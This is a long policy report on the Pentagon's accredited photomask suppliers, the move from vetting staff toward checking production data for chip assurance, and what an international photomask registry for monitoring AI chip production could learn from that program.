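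Macricostas's wording does not rule out other trusted mask makers. A foreign company could have an accredited site in the United States, Allen could be trusted but not high-end, and a government laboratory could make masks non-commercially.

A company with an American headquarters can still have extensive foreign connections. Photronics earned about 82 percent of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, and two of its eleven factories are in China. It runs a mask company in Xiamen as a joint venture with Dai Nippon Printing of Japan. Its Boise site can still be secure, but these connections are why the government has to consider more than the location of a company's headquarters when it reviews foreign influence.

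### Is Round Rock accredited?

Tekscend Photomask's *Information on Certifications* shows that Toppan's Round Rock factory now belongs to Tekscend, the new name of Toppan's mask business. If the factory is accredited, that would explain how GlobalFoundries replaced some of the trusted masks it had made at Burlington.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Toppan's Round Rock site is accredited. Toppan agreed in 2019 to take over the mask services that Burlington had been providing, and Burlington's work had included trusted masks. Macricostas's reference to companies headquartered in the United States would also make sense if a Japanese competitor had an accredited American site. And the *Certificate of Approval* (2025) from LRQA, a commercial certification company, covers the manufacture of "Photomasks and Secure Product" at Round Rock.

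But the certificate is for ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. It does not define "secure product", and a company can hold it without having security clearances or dealing with DMEA. Toppan could also have met GlobalFoundries' ordinary needs while Photronics took over the trusted orders. Japanese ownership would not rule out accreditation, since GlobalFoundries is accredited and also has a foreign majority owner. Round Rock's accreditation remains unconfirmed.

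The factory was probably not the source of the finest trusted masks. Tekscend's current expansion is meant to let it make 12-nanometre masks, which implies that it could not do so before. Frank Lee, who runs Photronics' Asian operations, said on the December 2025 call that Photronics was the only high-end merchant supplier in the United States. If both statements are accurate, the trusted 12-nanometre masks for Malta most likely come from Photronics' plant in Boise, unless another chip maker's captive shop has agreed to supply them.

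### The 2026 expansions

Photronics announced the Allen expansion in late 2024. In December 2025 it expected to begin installing machines within months, have customers test and approve the masks in the spring, and earn its first revenue later in 2026. In August 2026 it was still aiming for first revenue late in the fiscal quarter that ended in October. Photronics should report whether it met that target in its next results, due in December. It expects to use the new capacity fully in fiscal year 2027.

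The new machines at Allen are for what Macricostas called midrange processes, such as 65 nanometres, and he specifically ruled out 14. Boise has been making some of these midrange masks, and moving them to Allen will free machines at Boise for finer work. Both sites will gain capacity, but the finest masks will still come only from Boise.

The move could help the Pentagon because several processes it requires from its foundry are in the older range, including 90 and 130 nanometres. Any benefit will depend on how much of the new capacity Photronics makes available for trusted orders and whether Allen's accreditation covers the new equipment.

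Photronics has lowered its forecast of spending on plant and equipment for fiscal year 2026 from about $330 million to between $255 million and $305 million. It said it had not cancelled any projects and that some machines would arrive later. These figures cover the whole company, including a large expansion in South Korea, so they do not show how much it is spending at Allen.

The Round Rock expansion could have a larger effect on the supply of advanced masks. Tekscend plans to invest more than $223 million to increase the factory's capacity by over 40 percent and extend its production to 12 nanometres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Tekscend Photomask* (2026). The state is contributing $15.2 million, and the project will create about 50 jobs. Tekscend is carrying out the work in phases, and the January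 announcement gave no completion date.

If finished, the Round Rock site would give the United States a second merchant source of 12-nanometre masks. DMEA would have to accredit the factory for that work before the Pentagon could use it as a second trusted source.

Neither expansion would supply masks for chips with the smallest features, which require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and masks that reflect it instead of letting it through. Photronics can supply EUV masks with the help of partners but cannot yet do every step itself. It told investors in August 2026 that it would wait for enough demand from outside customers before making the large investment required. If DMEA wanted to accredit a chip process that uses EUV, it would also have to find a trusted source of EUV masks. A chip maker's captive shop might be the quickest option, but the masks and the chips would then come from the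 same company.

### Few sites to inspect, and few to lose

The small number of sites makes oversight easier. DMEA can get to know each shop's staff, machines and records, and a team could visit Boise, Allen and Round Rock in a week. Visiting all the accredited design sites, which already numbered 37 in January 2016, would take far longer.

Trusted work is harder to track inside the mask shops because they also fill orders for hundreds of commercial customers. An inspector who looks only at trusted orders would miss a stolen design that someone had entered as a commercial job. To check for this, the inspector would have to examine other customers' confidential designs, or at least compare the shop's total use of blank plates and machine time with its order book.

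Some mask sets also come from more than one shop. In MarketBeat's transcript, Photronics executives say that chip makers with captive shops increasingly send some masks to merchant shops, including masks for the less critical layers of advanced chips. The complete set then exists only at the chip factory, so no single mask maker can account for all of it. In a trusted order, every shop that makes part of the set would have to be accredited.

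If an accredited mask shop were lost, a foundry could keep printing chips with the masks it already had until one needed repair or replacement. New designs would stop much sooner, especially those for 12-nanometre chips if Boise is the only trusted source. A program could then ask for an exception to buy its masks outside the trusted flow.

The Allen project suggests how long a replacement might take. Photronics' target date for first revenue was nearly two years after it announced the expansion, even though it already had a working, accredited factory there. A new site for more advanced masks would also need clearances, accreditation and customers' approval. An emergency might speed up the paperwork, but some of the machines would still take a year or more to arrive.

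Accreditation limits where the Pentagon may buy its masks, but unaccredited companies can make them too. Photronics has eight factories outside the United States, and Lee told investors that quite a few new mask makers had opened in China. These new companies compete mainly in masks for older processes, and many weapons still use chips made with those processes. Someone who stole the design data for such a chip would not need access to the plants in Boise or Allen to get masks made.

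## 2017 to 2026: vetting people or checking production data

Under accreditation, the Pentagon trusts a chip because it trusts the people who made it and the way they work. Around 2017, officials began looking for a way to use factories with unvetted staff. The Department of Defense wrote in its May 2017 budget papers that about 30 percent of its major weapons programs relied on a single accredited foundry for advanced chips.

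The alternative they developed, microelectronics quantifiable assurance (MQA), is to check a chip's integrity using design and factory data. Companies already collect most of this data to find defects. Independent engineers would search it for signs of tampering, and the factory would not need cleared staff or DMEA's approval.

### What the records could reveal

Coleman's panel, which reviewed the approach for Congress in 2023, gave several examples of what analysts might look for.

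The simplest sign of possible tampering is an unexplained delay. A factory log shows when each batch of wafers reached a machine and when it left. If a batch waited far longer than usual between two steps, someone may have used the time to tamper with it. Most long waits have innocent causes, though. The log that Muldavin showed for GlobalFoundries included a wait of 24.5 days. Analysts need to know how long batches normally wait for each machine, and someone at the factory has to explain the exceptions.

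Analysts look for an altered process by comparing batches. Suppose a saboteur weakens one chemical treatment in a batch of missile chips so that they will wear out early. The batch's machine settings and later electrical measurements should differ from those of other batches made to the same recipe. The comparison would not work if the saboteur changed the recipe for every customer, but then commercial chips would start to fail too.

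Overproduction means making extra chips from a customer's design, to sell or to study. Suppose a customer orders 25 wafers, and the foundry delivers 24 and records one as scrap, so all 25 are accounted for. If the factory log shows that one of the masks printed 50 wafers, someone has to explain the other 25. Staff may have stripped off a badly printed film and printed the layer again, but the log should show that too.

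Analysts can also check the design before it reaches the factory. They can compare the list of ready-made circuit blocks with the chip's floor plan and ask about any block that is on the plan but not the list.

All these checks depend on accurate records. A saboteur with access to the factory's computers could alter the log as well as the wafer. The false entry would have to match records from many other machines, which makes tampering harder, but the factory controls those records too.

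The weapons program has to decide what to do with the results. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes a three-part method. The program estimates the threats to its chip, then plans protections and justifies any remaining risk. Finally, an independent body checks whether the analysis and plan are complete and correct. The Pentagon first intended that body to be the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a network of government laboratories that specialise in hardware and software security.

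### The GPS receiver chip

The approach grew out of a program to build a new military GPS receiver. An enemy can easily jam GPS signals, or imitate them to send a user off course. Military receivers can use M-code, a more powerful, encrypted signal, and the program needed a small, low-power custom chip to process it. Coleman's panel said that no accredited or export-compliant factory had the necessary technology. The program and its suppliers looked for another design or technology, or requirements they could relax, but found none that would work.

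The program asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to exempt it from the rule requiring accredited suppliers, and the office refused. The program then wrote an analysis of how it would protect the chip at an unaccredited factory and discussed it with government laboratories. The acquisition chief approved this plan as a pilot. The plan's protections overlap by more than 80 percent with the later draft guidance for the first level of quantifiable assurance.

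Export rules were a separate obstacle. The program argued that a chip should not count as a military item if it leaves the factory without military features and the user loads them later. The State Department issued a clarification along these lines in August 2019, and the suppliers obtained rulings that their chips, as manufactured, were not subject to the arms regulations. Loading the features later also helps protect secrets, because a factory cannot leak functions it never receives. The Pentagon invited bids in December 2019.

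By August 2023, a program had won permission to use a commercial foundry, but its chips were still in design and verification, so there were no production records to check. The case therefore demonstrated less than the panel wrote, which was that commercial foundries can meet the Pentagon's requirements.

The program required its suppliers to hand over all their design information, but the files arrived without some critical circuit blocks that belonged to other companies. This had already limited how far government engineers could rebuild the design and verify it themselves.

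### Deadlines from Congress

In three annual defense authorization acts, Congress pressed for a wider choice of suppliers. The chip industry was consolidating quickly. In the 15 months to October 2015, 21 mergers and acquisitions worth more than $51 billion were completed or pending, according to SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016).

The act for fiscal year 2017, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–328* (2016), required the Pentagon to write a strategy that would give it assured access to trusted chips by the end of September 2019. The strategy had to include ways to add suppliers and use the newest commercial technology. The Secretary of Defense also had to issue a directive by that date explaining how Pentagon organisations could obtain such chips.

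The act also redefined trust as confidence that chips "function as intended and are free of exploitable vulnerabilities". The 2004 definition, which the Trusted Foundry Program still used, concerned the integrity of people and processes. Shanahan, a Pentagon official responsible for hardware assurance, acknowledged in *Field Programmable Gate Array (FPGA) Assurance* (2017) that the two definitions were confusing people, some of whom had begun to speak of "big T" and "little T" trust. Shanahan thought the department could combine them. However, a sound chip from an unvetted factory could satisfy the 2016 definition, if the Pentagon had enough evidence about the chip, but not the 2004 one.

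The act for fiscal year 2020, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116–92* (2019), went further by covering every chip the Pentagon buys, including commercial ones. The department had to set supply-chain and security standards by 1 January 2021, and its purchases had to meet them from 1 January 2023. Congress allowed an exception when no product met the standards or when those that did were prohibitively expensive. Congress also wanted suppliers to be able to sell commercial products from the same production lines.

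Congress asked for standards on manufacturing location, company ownership, workforce and access during production, most of which DMEA or the security agency already examines. It did not choose between the two approaches, and the Pentagon decided to use quantifiable assurance to meet the law for advanced custom chips.

The act for fiscal year 2021 extended the strategy, which now had to assess the merits of a national laboratory for chip research and consider a semiconductor manufacturing corporation that would draw on private capital, according to AIP's *FY21 NDAA Enacted*. Another part of the act, in the U.S. Code (2020), described the security standards as "measurably secure", wording closer to that of quantifiable assurance.

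The Pentagon missed the January 2021 deadline. In July 2022 two of its officials were still presenting work on the standards at an industry workshop (Rink and Lin, *Microelectronics Standards for DoD FY20 NDAA Section 224*, 2022). In August 2023, seven months after purchases were supposed to comply with the standards, Coleman's panel found that no standard for chip assurance existed.

### What the inspector general found

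In May 2020 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernization told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would adopt "zero trust", the principle that no purchase is safe until someone has validated it. In October the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, announced an evaluation of the change (*Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition from a Trusted Foundry Model*, 2020).

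Officials in the research office told the inspector general that they wanted to abandon accreditation for leading-edge chipmaking mainly because an advanced factory needs specialists from all over the world, so it cannot succeed commercially under the trusted foundry rules, and because commercial pressure was leaving accredited foundries with increasingly obsolete processes. They also argued that the rules took no account of chips whose secret functions a user can load after manufacture.

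The evaluation, published in May 2022, found that the Pentagon had plans for the new method but no standards or instructions for carrying it out. The officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the difficulty of writing new procedures in the time available. The Pentagon had wanted the NSA to analyse the threats and to lead the work jointly with the Navy's engineering centre at Crane, Indiana. In April 2021 the NSA declined to be joint leader because it could not expand its capacity quickly enough.

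The department's position had shifted since the start of the evaluation, when its documents described DMEA's approach as one "which is being phased out". In February 2022 the research office replied that it did not intend the new method to replace DMEA's accreditation, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one of the protections. In April the deputy under secretary for research and engineering added that the department could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method gave the required protection. The deputy also accused the DoD Inspector General of mischaracterising how well the trusted foundry model worked. The inspector general answered that the evaluation had not judged the effectiveness of either approach.

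A congressional committee objected to the April reply, saying the department was setting "an insurmountable hurdle" by demanding proof that quantifiable assurance protected chips at least as well as a trusted foundry. The committee had a point, because the Pentagon has never published a measure of how much protection accreditation gives, so no one can show that a new method matches it. Still, the deputy had good reason to keep a working system for protecting secrets rather than replace it with a prototype. The committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review.

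### The 2023 review

Coleman's panel of 27 experts met in person four times and reached a consensus. Its members came from the government, universities, defense contractors and the chip industry. They included employees of Intel, Microsoft, Raytheon and Synopsys, which all took part in the pilot that the panel was assessing. DMEA and GlobalFoundries briefed the panel but had no members on it. The panel's conclusions are more critical of quantifiable assurance than its membership might suggest, but several members' employers stood to gain from the approach.

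The panel rated each stage of a custom chip's life for two dangers, that someone alters the chip and that someone learns its secrets, taking into account the protections already available. The table shows the ratings from design to configuration, when a user loads software or settings into the chip.

| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
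| Design verification | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Mask making | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration | High | Depends on the program |

Each rating combines how much harm an attack would do and how likely it is to succeed. The panel considered the harm from an altered chip to be high at every stage, so mask and wafer fabrication were rated least vulnerable only because the panel thought an attack there was unlikely to succeed. Machines do most of the work in an advanced factory and measure the results continually, and the panel believed it would be extremely difficult for an enemy to change anything unnoticed. It recommended that the Pentagon spend any additional money on design, packaging, testing and configuration, where the Pentagon also has more influence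 over how companies work.

These ratings are expert judgements. The public version of the review contains no attack statistics or experiments to support them, though the panel also heard classified briefings on threats. The ratings also seem to contradict the Defense Science Board's 2005 warning about mask data. Eighteen years of automation may explain part of the difference, and how the panel divided the work may explain another part. The panel didn't rate mask data parsing separately, so an attack on the files that drive the mask-writing machine could fall under design or under mask making.

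The ratings also apply to few of the program's own suppliers. The panel focused on digital custom chips made with the newest kinds of transistor, at or beyond the limit of what DMEA had accredited. Many accredited plants are older and rely more on people. The panel thought production data would add little at a plant with no automation, and recommended a separate study of older and analog chips.

Its main criticism of accreditation was that the trusted flow protects secrecy, yet "assumes but does not verify" that ordinary commercial practice keeps chips unaltered. This broadly matches what DMEA asks of suppliers but may be slightly too harsh, since the required process controls and audits make some alterations harder to hide.

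The panel also criticized the name of the alternative, "quantifiable assurance." It called the term a misnomer because nobody can measure assurance as a number, although analysts can weigh the evidence for it.

The panel advised the Pentagon to stop choosing between vetting people and checking production data. Every program would start with a good commercial process and add data checks. Programs with export-controlled or classified designs would also apply the relevant restrictions on who may see them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the panel wanted less investment in the trusted foundry approach. That is a fair summary of one slide, but the panel also recommended adequate funding for DMEA and the continued use of trusted foundries for secret designs.

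### Where the review contradicts itself

The review is unreliable on the history of the program. It states that the trusted foundry originated in the 2014 sale of IBM's chip business, but that sale came ten years after the first contract and gave an existing foundry a new owner. Dan Marrujo of DMEA told a National Academies workshop in 2016 that the program was a response to the 2003 strategy.

The review is also inconsistent about what the program covers. One slide describes the trusted foundry as something GlobalFoundries offers, while another describes it as DMEA's process for obtaining parts from a select group of suppliers. When comparing the two approaches, the panel writes that the trusted foundry deals only with fabrication, but it later lists design, mask making, wafer making and packaging among the stages that trusted flows protect.

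The narrow description leaves out DMEA's accreditation of design, packaging and testing. This makes quantifiable assurance look broader by comparison and supports the panel's complaint that past efforts did little for the riskiest stages. The complaint is stronger if it refers to integrity alone, because a design company can be accredited without anyone searching its designs for hidden circuits.

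### The pilot on three chips

The most important trial of quantifiable assurance was part of Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a program that Microsoft led for the Pentagon. RAMP is separate from RAMP-C, which paid for test chips on Intel's 18A process. BAE designed two of the trial's three chips, a processor for use in space and a chip that mixes analog and digital circuits. Raytheon designed the third, a digital transceiver. Intel made two on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made one on its 12-nanometre process.

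Design work began in November 2021, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023. Coleman's panel reported that both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the government asked for. The companies already recorded all of it except the country of origin. Most of the extra work came from doing this for the first time, and the panel expected it to decrease with practice and automation.

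Data rights were a major difficulty. Chip designers license circuit blocks and design software from other companies, and the licenses restrict who may see them. Some files could go only to named individuals. Some software vendors required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could view their tools' output, which government engineers need to verify a design. The panel doubted that these arrangements would work for many programs at once.

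Analysts also struggled with the data they did receive. Each company used its own format and assembled the files by hand. The panel compared searching so much material to looking for small needles in large haystacks. Engineers tended to examine one kind of record at a time because connecting different kinds by hand was very hard. The panel suggested machine learning as an aid and gave "reticle locations" as an example, which probably refers to records of where each mask was.

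The panel reported that the checks had found "inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities, and gaps" in the design data. It did not describe them or suggest that anyone had caused them deliberately.

In August 2023 analysts were still evaluating the pilot's production records, so the panel could not report whether delays, altered settings or extra wafers stood out in practice. Two research organisations, Battelle and MITRE, had examined the pilot as red teams, meaning they looked at it from an attacker's side. But the review does not mention the most direct test of the idea, which would be to secretly alter a wafer or a log and see whether the analysts noticed.

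The pilot also left out programmable chips, off-the-shelf chips, and packaging, which the panel rated one of the most dangerous stages. It tried only the first of three levels of protection. These limits were partly due to a lack of staff. According to the panel, RAMP and a related packaging program together had less than one full-time government employee and about three contractors.

If analysts raise a concern months after the factory has finished the wafers, the weapons program may have to pay for a new batch and wait for it. The panel asked for guidance on how much risk a program should accept, since the records will rarely prove that a chip is good or bad.

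### The case for accreditation

Accreditation's strongest advantage over checking production data is that it helps keep secrets. A technician can photograph the layout of a cipher chip without slowing a batch, changing a machine setting or using an extra wafer, so the theft leaves no trace in the data. Data checks can reveal some misuse of a design, such as overproduction, but only after the factory has the design. Rules on classified and export-controlled information also limit access by clearance or nationality, and analyzing factory records cannot satisfy those rules.

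The program's independent assessors also check on accredited suppliers and guide their staff. Coleman's panel wanted to add similar assessors to the new method. Unlike a remote analyst reading machine logs, someone on site can ask why a cabinet is unlocked.

The trusted foundry also comes with a supply contract and TAPO's help with small orders, which quantifiable assurance does not include. A manufacturer could provide perfect data about a military chip and then decline the next order, although IBM's exit showed that a contract gives only limited protection against that.

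The new method also needs the foundry's consent. A foundry that earns almost all its money from commercial customers has little reason to share its most closely guarded manufacturing data for a few wafers. DMEA has leverage over companies that want accreditation, because they must accept DMEA's conditions or lose the trusted work.

Defenders of accreditation have a weaker answer on cleared staff. A security clearance makes an employee less likely to spy or sabotage, but cleared people have done both, and the panel considered the trusted flow vulnerable for this reason. Data checks could catch a cleared employee who altered a batch, and clearances could deter someone who knows how to falsify the data. The case for using both is therefore stronger than the case for either alone, at least for chips that justify the cost.

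### The security record

Neither the inspector general's 2022 evaluation nor Coleman's review describes tampering or a leak at an accredited supplier, but neither was designed to look for either. The inspector general examined the transition to a new method, and parts of the published report are blacked out. The review panel examined the merits of two approaches and kept its threat briefings classified.

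In March 2020 the inspector general reported on an audit of hotline allegations about DMEA. The public summary, included in the 2022 evaluation, concerns DMEA's own chip plant. The inspector general found that DMEA generally met its customers' requests and asked the department to decide whether it still needed the plant. The summary does not mention tampering.

The absence of incidents from such reports is weak evidence of security, because the public hears of an incident only if someone detects it and then discloses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators detect one incident in ten and disclose one in five of those. Each incident then has a 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, chance of becoming public. If ten incidents had occurred, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, compared with 100 percent if none had occurred.

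The true figures are unknown, but there are reasons to think both are low. The trusted flow does not normally include searching finished chips for hidden changes, which are hard to find by testing. An agency that found a backdoor in a weapon would have good reason to classify the discovery.

The absence of reported cases is stronger evidence against crude sabotage than against subtler attacks. If an attack made large numbers of chips fail, customers would notice during testing or in service, and so many people would know that it would be hard to keep quiet. A hidden circuit that waits for a signal, or a copied design file, could go undiscovered for as long as the weapon is in use.

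### The 2025 instruction

On 27 June 2025 the Pentagon issued Instruction 5200.50, the directive that Congress had originally wanted by September 2019. It gives the military departments and agencies three ways to meet their needs for chips, which they may combine:

- accredited suppliers;
- evidence-based assurance, which the Department of Defense defines as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data;
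- other risk-based methods that the head of the department or agency has approved.

The instruction still directs buyers of custom chips to an accredited supplier when one is available, so a program that needs a custom 12-nanometre chip would normally order it from the accredited GlobalFoundries factory in Malta, New York. If the program needs a process that no accredited supplier offers, it can use either of the other routes. A program that buys a programmable chip can rely on evidence from the start.

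The instruction no longer uses the word "quantifiable", a change Coleman's panel would have wanted. It also includes both meanings of trust that Shanahan described, defining a trusted chip by whether it works as intended and an accredited supplier by the integrity of its people and processes. Using an accredited supplier now counts as one piece of evidence about a chip, along with its security features, its test results, precautions against counterfeits and the management of licensed circuit blocks.

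That list does not include the factory's production records. Programs may still ask for them as other evidence, but the instruction does not require programs to look for delays, altered settings or extra wafers. DMEA gained influence under the new arrangement. It still accredits suppliers, and it now also helps set the procedures and criteria for evidence-based assurance, while the research office develops the technical methods.

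It is hard to tell how the Pentagon has applied the instruction since. Each department and agency must write its own procedures and keep records, but the instruction does not require them to report how often their programs use each route or what evidence they accept. Intel's 18A process could be a revealing case, because a program that orders a custom chip on it without accreditation will have to decide how much of Intel's factory data it needs to see.

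## What an international photomask registry could take from the program

The Pentagon's list of accredited suppliers shows which companies may make masks for a trusted order, while a photomask registry would list the masks themselves. States that had agreed to limit AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI systems, would require every mask shop on their territory to report each mask it made. Inspectors from other countries could then look for undeclared chips.

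The idea relies on masks being made before wafers are printed, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* confirms. Anyone making an undeclared AI chip would first need a mask set, and would have to either keep it out of the registry or enter it under a false description. Inspectors at the factory would read the identifiers of the masks in storage and in the printing machines and look each one up in the registry. An unlisted mask would be strong evidence of undeclared production.

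A few dozen masks are also easier to track than the chips printed from them, which can number in the millions. But a list of masks cannot show how many chips a factory has made. A company that had declared 10,000 wafers could print 15,000 from the same registered masks. Inspectors would need the factory's logs to notice, much as analysts do when they check a military chip for overproduction. They would also need a count of the masks that existed before the registry opened, because the makers of today's AI chips already have the masks for them.

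### Proposals to monitor chip production

Most published proposals start with finished chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a "Secure Chips Agreement" in four phases. Each advanced AI chip would first receive a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. Suppliers would then keep a chain of custody, and later chips would need built-in security features. Finally, members would withhold advanced chips from countries that had not joined.

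Plan A also depends on an international chip registry, according to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Under this plan the United States and China would agree to slow the development of advanced AI, and each would need to be sure the other was not secretly training larger models. AI chip factories, the chips' buyers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register with their government and accept inspections, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 defence of the plan.

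Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe factory monitoring in more detail. They want AI chips to carry a tamper-resistant security processor that can prove how the chip has behaved. An international body would register chip factories, relevant chips and some chipmaking machines to stop anyone making powerful chips without that processor. Inspectors would visit at random to check that a factory's production lines were not making unregistered AI chips, and that each registered machine was still on its registered line. The machines at the factory that makes the security processors might be locked to one approved design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorise any other. That lock comes close to a mask registry, because both control which designs a factory can print.

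Supporters of factory monitoring point out that there are few factories to watch. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and probably only two or three plants can run the 5-nanometre process behind most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because they expect hidden data centres to be hard to find and training to become easier to spread over many small sites.

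*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) contains the closest thing to a count of masks. A state could under-report the output of a declared chip factory, hide extra machines there, build a secret factory, or divert finished chips. To catch under-reporting, the paper suggests monitoring what each factory buys and looking for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials. For a mask shop, the material to monitor would be blank plates.

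These proposals borrow mainly from arms control. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares visits to data centres with inspections under the START nuclear treaty. Aarne and Petrie draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their chapter on overseeing production mentions neither photomasks nor the Trusted Foundry Program, although several of its measures, such as tamper-evident packaging, access controls and background checks, resemble those of a trusted flow. Scher and Thiergart's executive summary and Astral Codex Ten's essay don't mention the program either. The program's possible value to a registry therefore has to be inferred from its record.

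### How the two schemes differ

| | Trusted Foundry Program | Photomask registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cheat | Spies, saboteurs and dishonest employees | The factory and its own government |
| What the central list contains | Accredited sites and their services | Every mask |
| Coverage | Orders for which the customer requests the trusted flow | The entire output of every mask shop |
| Who inspects | Agencies of the US government | An international body, rival states or both |
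| Who must not see the designs | People without the required clearance or nationality | Competitors, foreign governments and perhaps the inspectors |
| Why companies take part | To win military orders | Their government requires it |

The Pentagon is buying chips for itself, so it has no reason to cheat and mainly needs to know whether it can trust a supplier's staff. In an agreement between rivals, a government may itself cheat, and the employees it trusts most would be the obvious people to help. Aarne and Petrie propose screening factory staff for links to national intelligence agencies. Under such a scheme, a security clearance, which DMEA treats as a qualification, could count against an inspector or a mask shop employee.

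DMEA does not publish how it scores applicants, which may make it harder for an outside spy to prepare for the examination. Aarne and Petrie argue that secrecy would achieve little under an international agreement, because the most likely attackers are member states that already know the procedures. They propose publishing the procedures, paying outsiders to find weaknesses, and rewarding teams that compromise the production process in authorised tests. The trusted flow has no comparable public test.

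A registry needs a common way to identify masks, and the industry does not yet have a complete one. At a 2024 meeting on supply-chain data, more than 250 experts gave first priority to shared definitions and standards for tracing semiconductor materials and data, according to NIST's *CHIPS R&D Semiconductor Supply Chain Trust and Assurance Data Standards Workshop*. More precise identifiers came third. A year earlier, Coleman's panel had found that commercial factories also lack a standard way of running their production lines.

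A mask identifier is of little use if the customer name recorded with it is false. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A registry could have listed the masks for those chips with correct identifiers but under a front company's name. The United States has since tried to prevent such purchases with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes as a response to Chinese companies' indirect access to foundries. The rule requires foundries to investigate who is behind an advanced chip design. A mask registry would need the same information, but DMEA's experience is of limited help because the government already knows most of its customers.

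The program's inspectors, from DMEA and the security agency, work for the government that wants the chips. A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) would model an AI inspectorate on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has long experience of inspecting private industry. The inspectorate would combine routine visits to the most important sites with inspections requested by a member state or triggered by unusual data. Aarne and Petrie would keep inspectors at the factory all the time, perhaps one from each major bloc.

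In arms control, formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected state has a powerful ally, because no other state wants to make the accusation. This weakness also matters for masks. The Uppsala proposal would address it by letting certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically. A shortage of plates in a mask shop's accounts would work well as a trigger because it is a number that nobody has to interpret as an accusation.

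**What stays secret.** *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the central difficulty as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. A complete set of mask files would be among the most valuable things a rival could obtain from a chip industry. A registry that stored them would put every chip company's secrets in one place.

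The registry could instead store a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* recommends hashes and digital signatures for linking design files, factory records and finished chips. A mask shop could keep its files, send the registry only the hashes, and open a mask's file when inspectors select that mask for a check.

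A hash shows that a file is unchanged but not whether the design is for a car chip or an AI chip, so someone eventually has to look at the pattern. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral third parties and ways to share data while preserving privacy. It also argues that no single technique is enough, and that the chips where an attack would do the most harm should get the strictest checks.

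A related problem is proving that the factory used the registered mask and not a substitute. *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask*, by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, describes a patented way to authenticate a mask for a customer who fears that an outside manufacturer used the wrong one, or one that someone had altered or replaced. International inspectors could use a similar method to match a physical mask to its registry entry, provided that the mask was registered honestly.

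A supplier that declines DMEA accreditation loses only the trusted orders, which are a small part of most companies' business. A registry could not be voluntary, because mask shops with something to hide would stay out, so each member state would have to make registration compulsory. The states would also need a reason to join, and the Secure Chips Agreement offers one by restricting non-members' access to advanced chips.

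Astral Codex Ten compares compulsory monitoring of AI chip factories with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and prove that their premises are secure, yet a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. The essay roughly estimates that similar rules would move AI chips from the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for regulatory nuisance. It also acknowledges that the drug rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. Something similar could happen with masks, which customers sometimes need within 24 hours. Requiring approval before a shop writes a mask would cause delays, but a registry could instead require a report afterwards, which would hardly slow the shop down.

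The medicine comparison is persuasive about cost but leaves out the hardest part, which is getting countries to rely on each other's inspections. The American government inspects American drug factories, and nobody expects China to rely on the results.

### Illustration: 40 trusted masks out of 1,000

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a mask shop makes and ships 1,000 masks a month. It makes 40 in a trusted flow and the other 960 for ordinary commercial customers.

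Suppose a shop can account for every file, plate, reject and receipt for its 40 trusted masks. In one month, all 960 of its commercial masks could be for permitted products. In another, 30 of the 960 could form a set for an undeclared AI chip, which the shop has entered under the name of a harmless customer. The records of the trusted masks would be the same in both months, so an inspector couldn't use them to tell the two months apart.

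The records of the 40 cannot even show that the shop made 1,000 masks and not 1,030. For that, the inspector needs an account of all the plates that enter and leave the building:

**blanks received = masks shipped + masks scrapped + change in stock**

Stock means every plate on the premises, whether blank, half-finished or ready to ship. Scrap includes blanks that break before anyone writes on them. The next table shows a month of honest reporting and a month in which the shop secretly makes and ships 30 extra masks.

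| | Honest month | Month with 30 secret masks |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks received | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Masks shipped, according to the shop | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Masks scrapped | 55 | 55 |
| Stock at the start | 300 | 300 |
| Stock at the end, counted by inspectors | 325 | 295 |
| Change in stock | +25 | −5 |
| Plates unaccounted for | 0 | 30 |

In the honest month, the total is 1,000 + 55 + 25 = 1,080. In the other month, it is 1,000 + 55 − 5 = 1,050, which leaves 30 plates unexplained.

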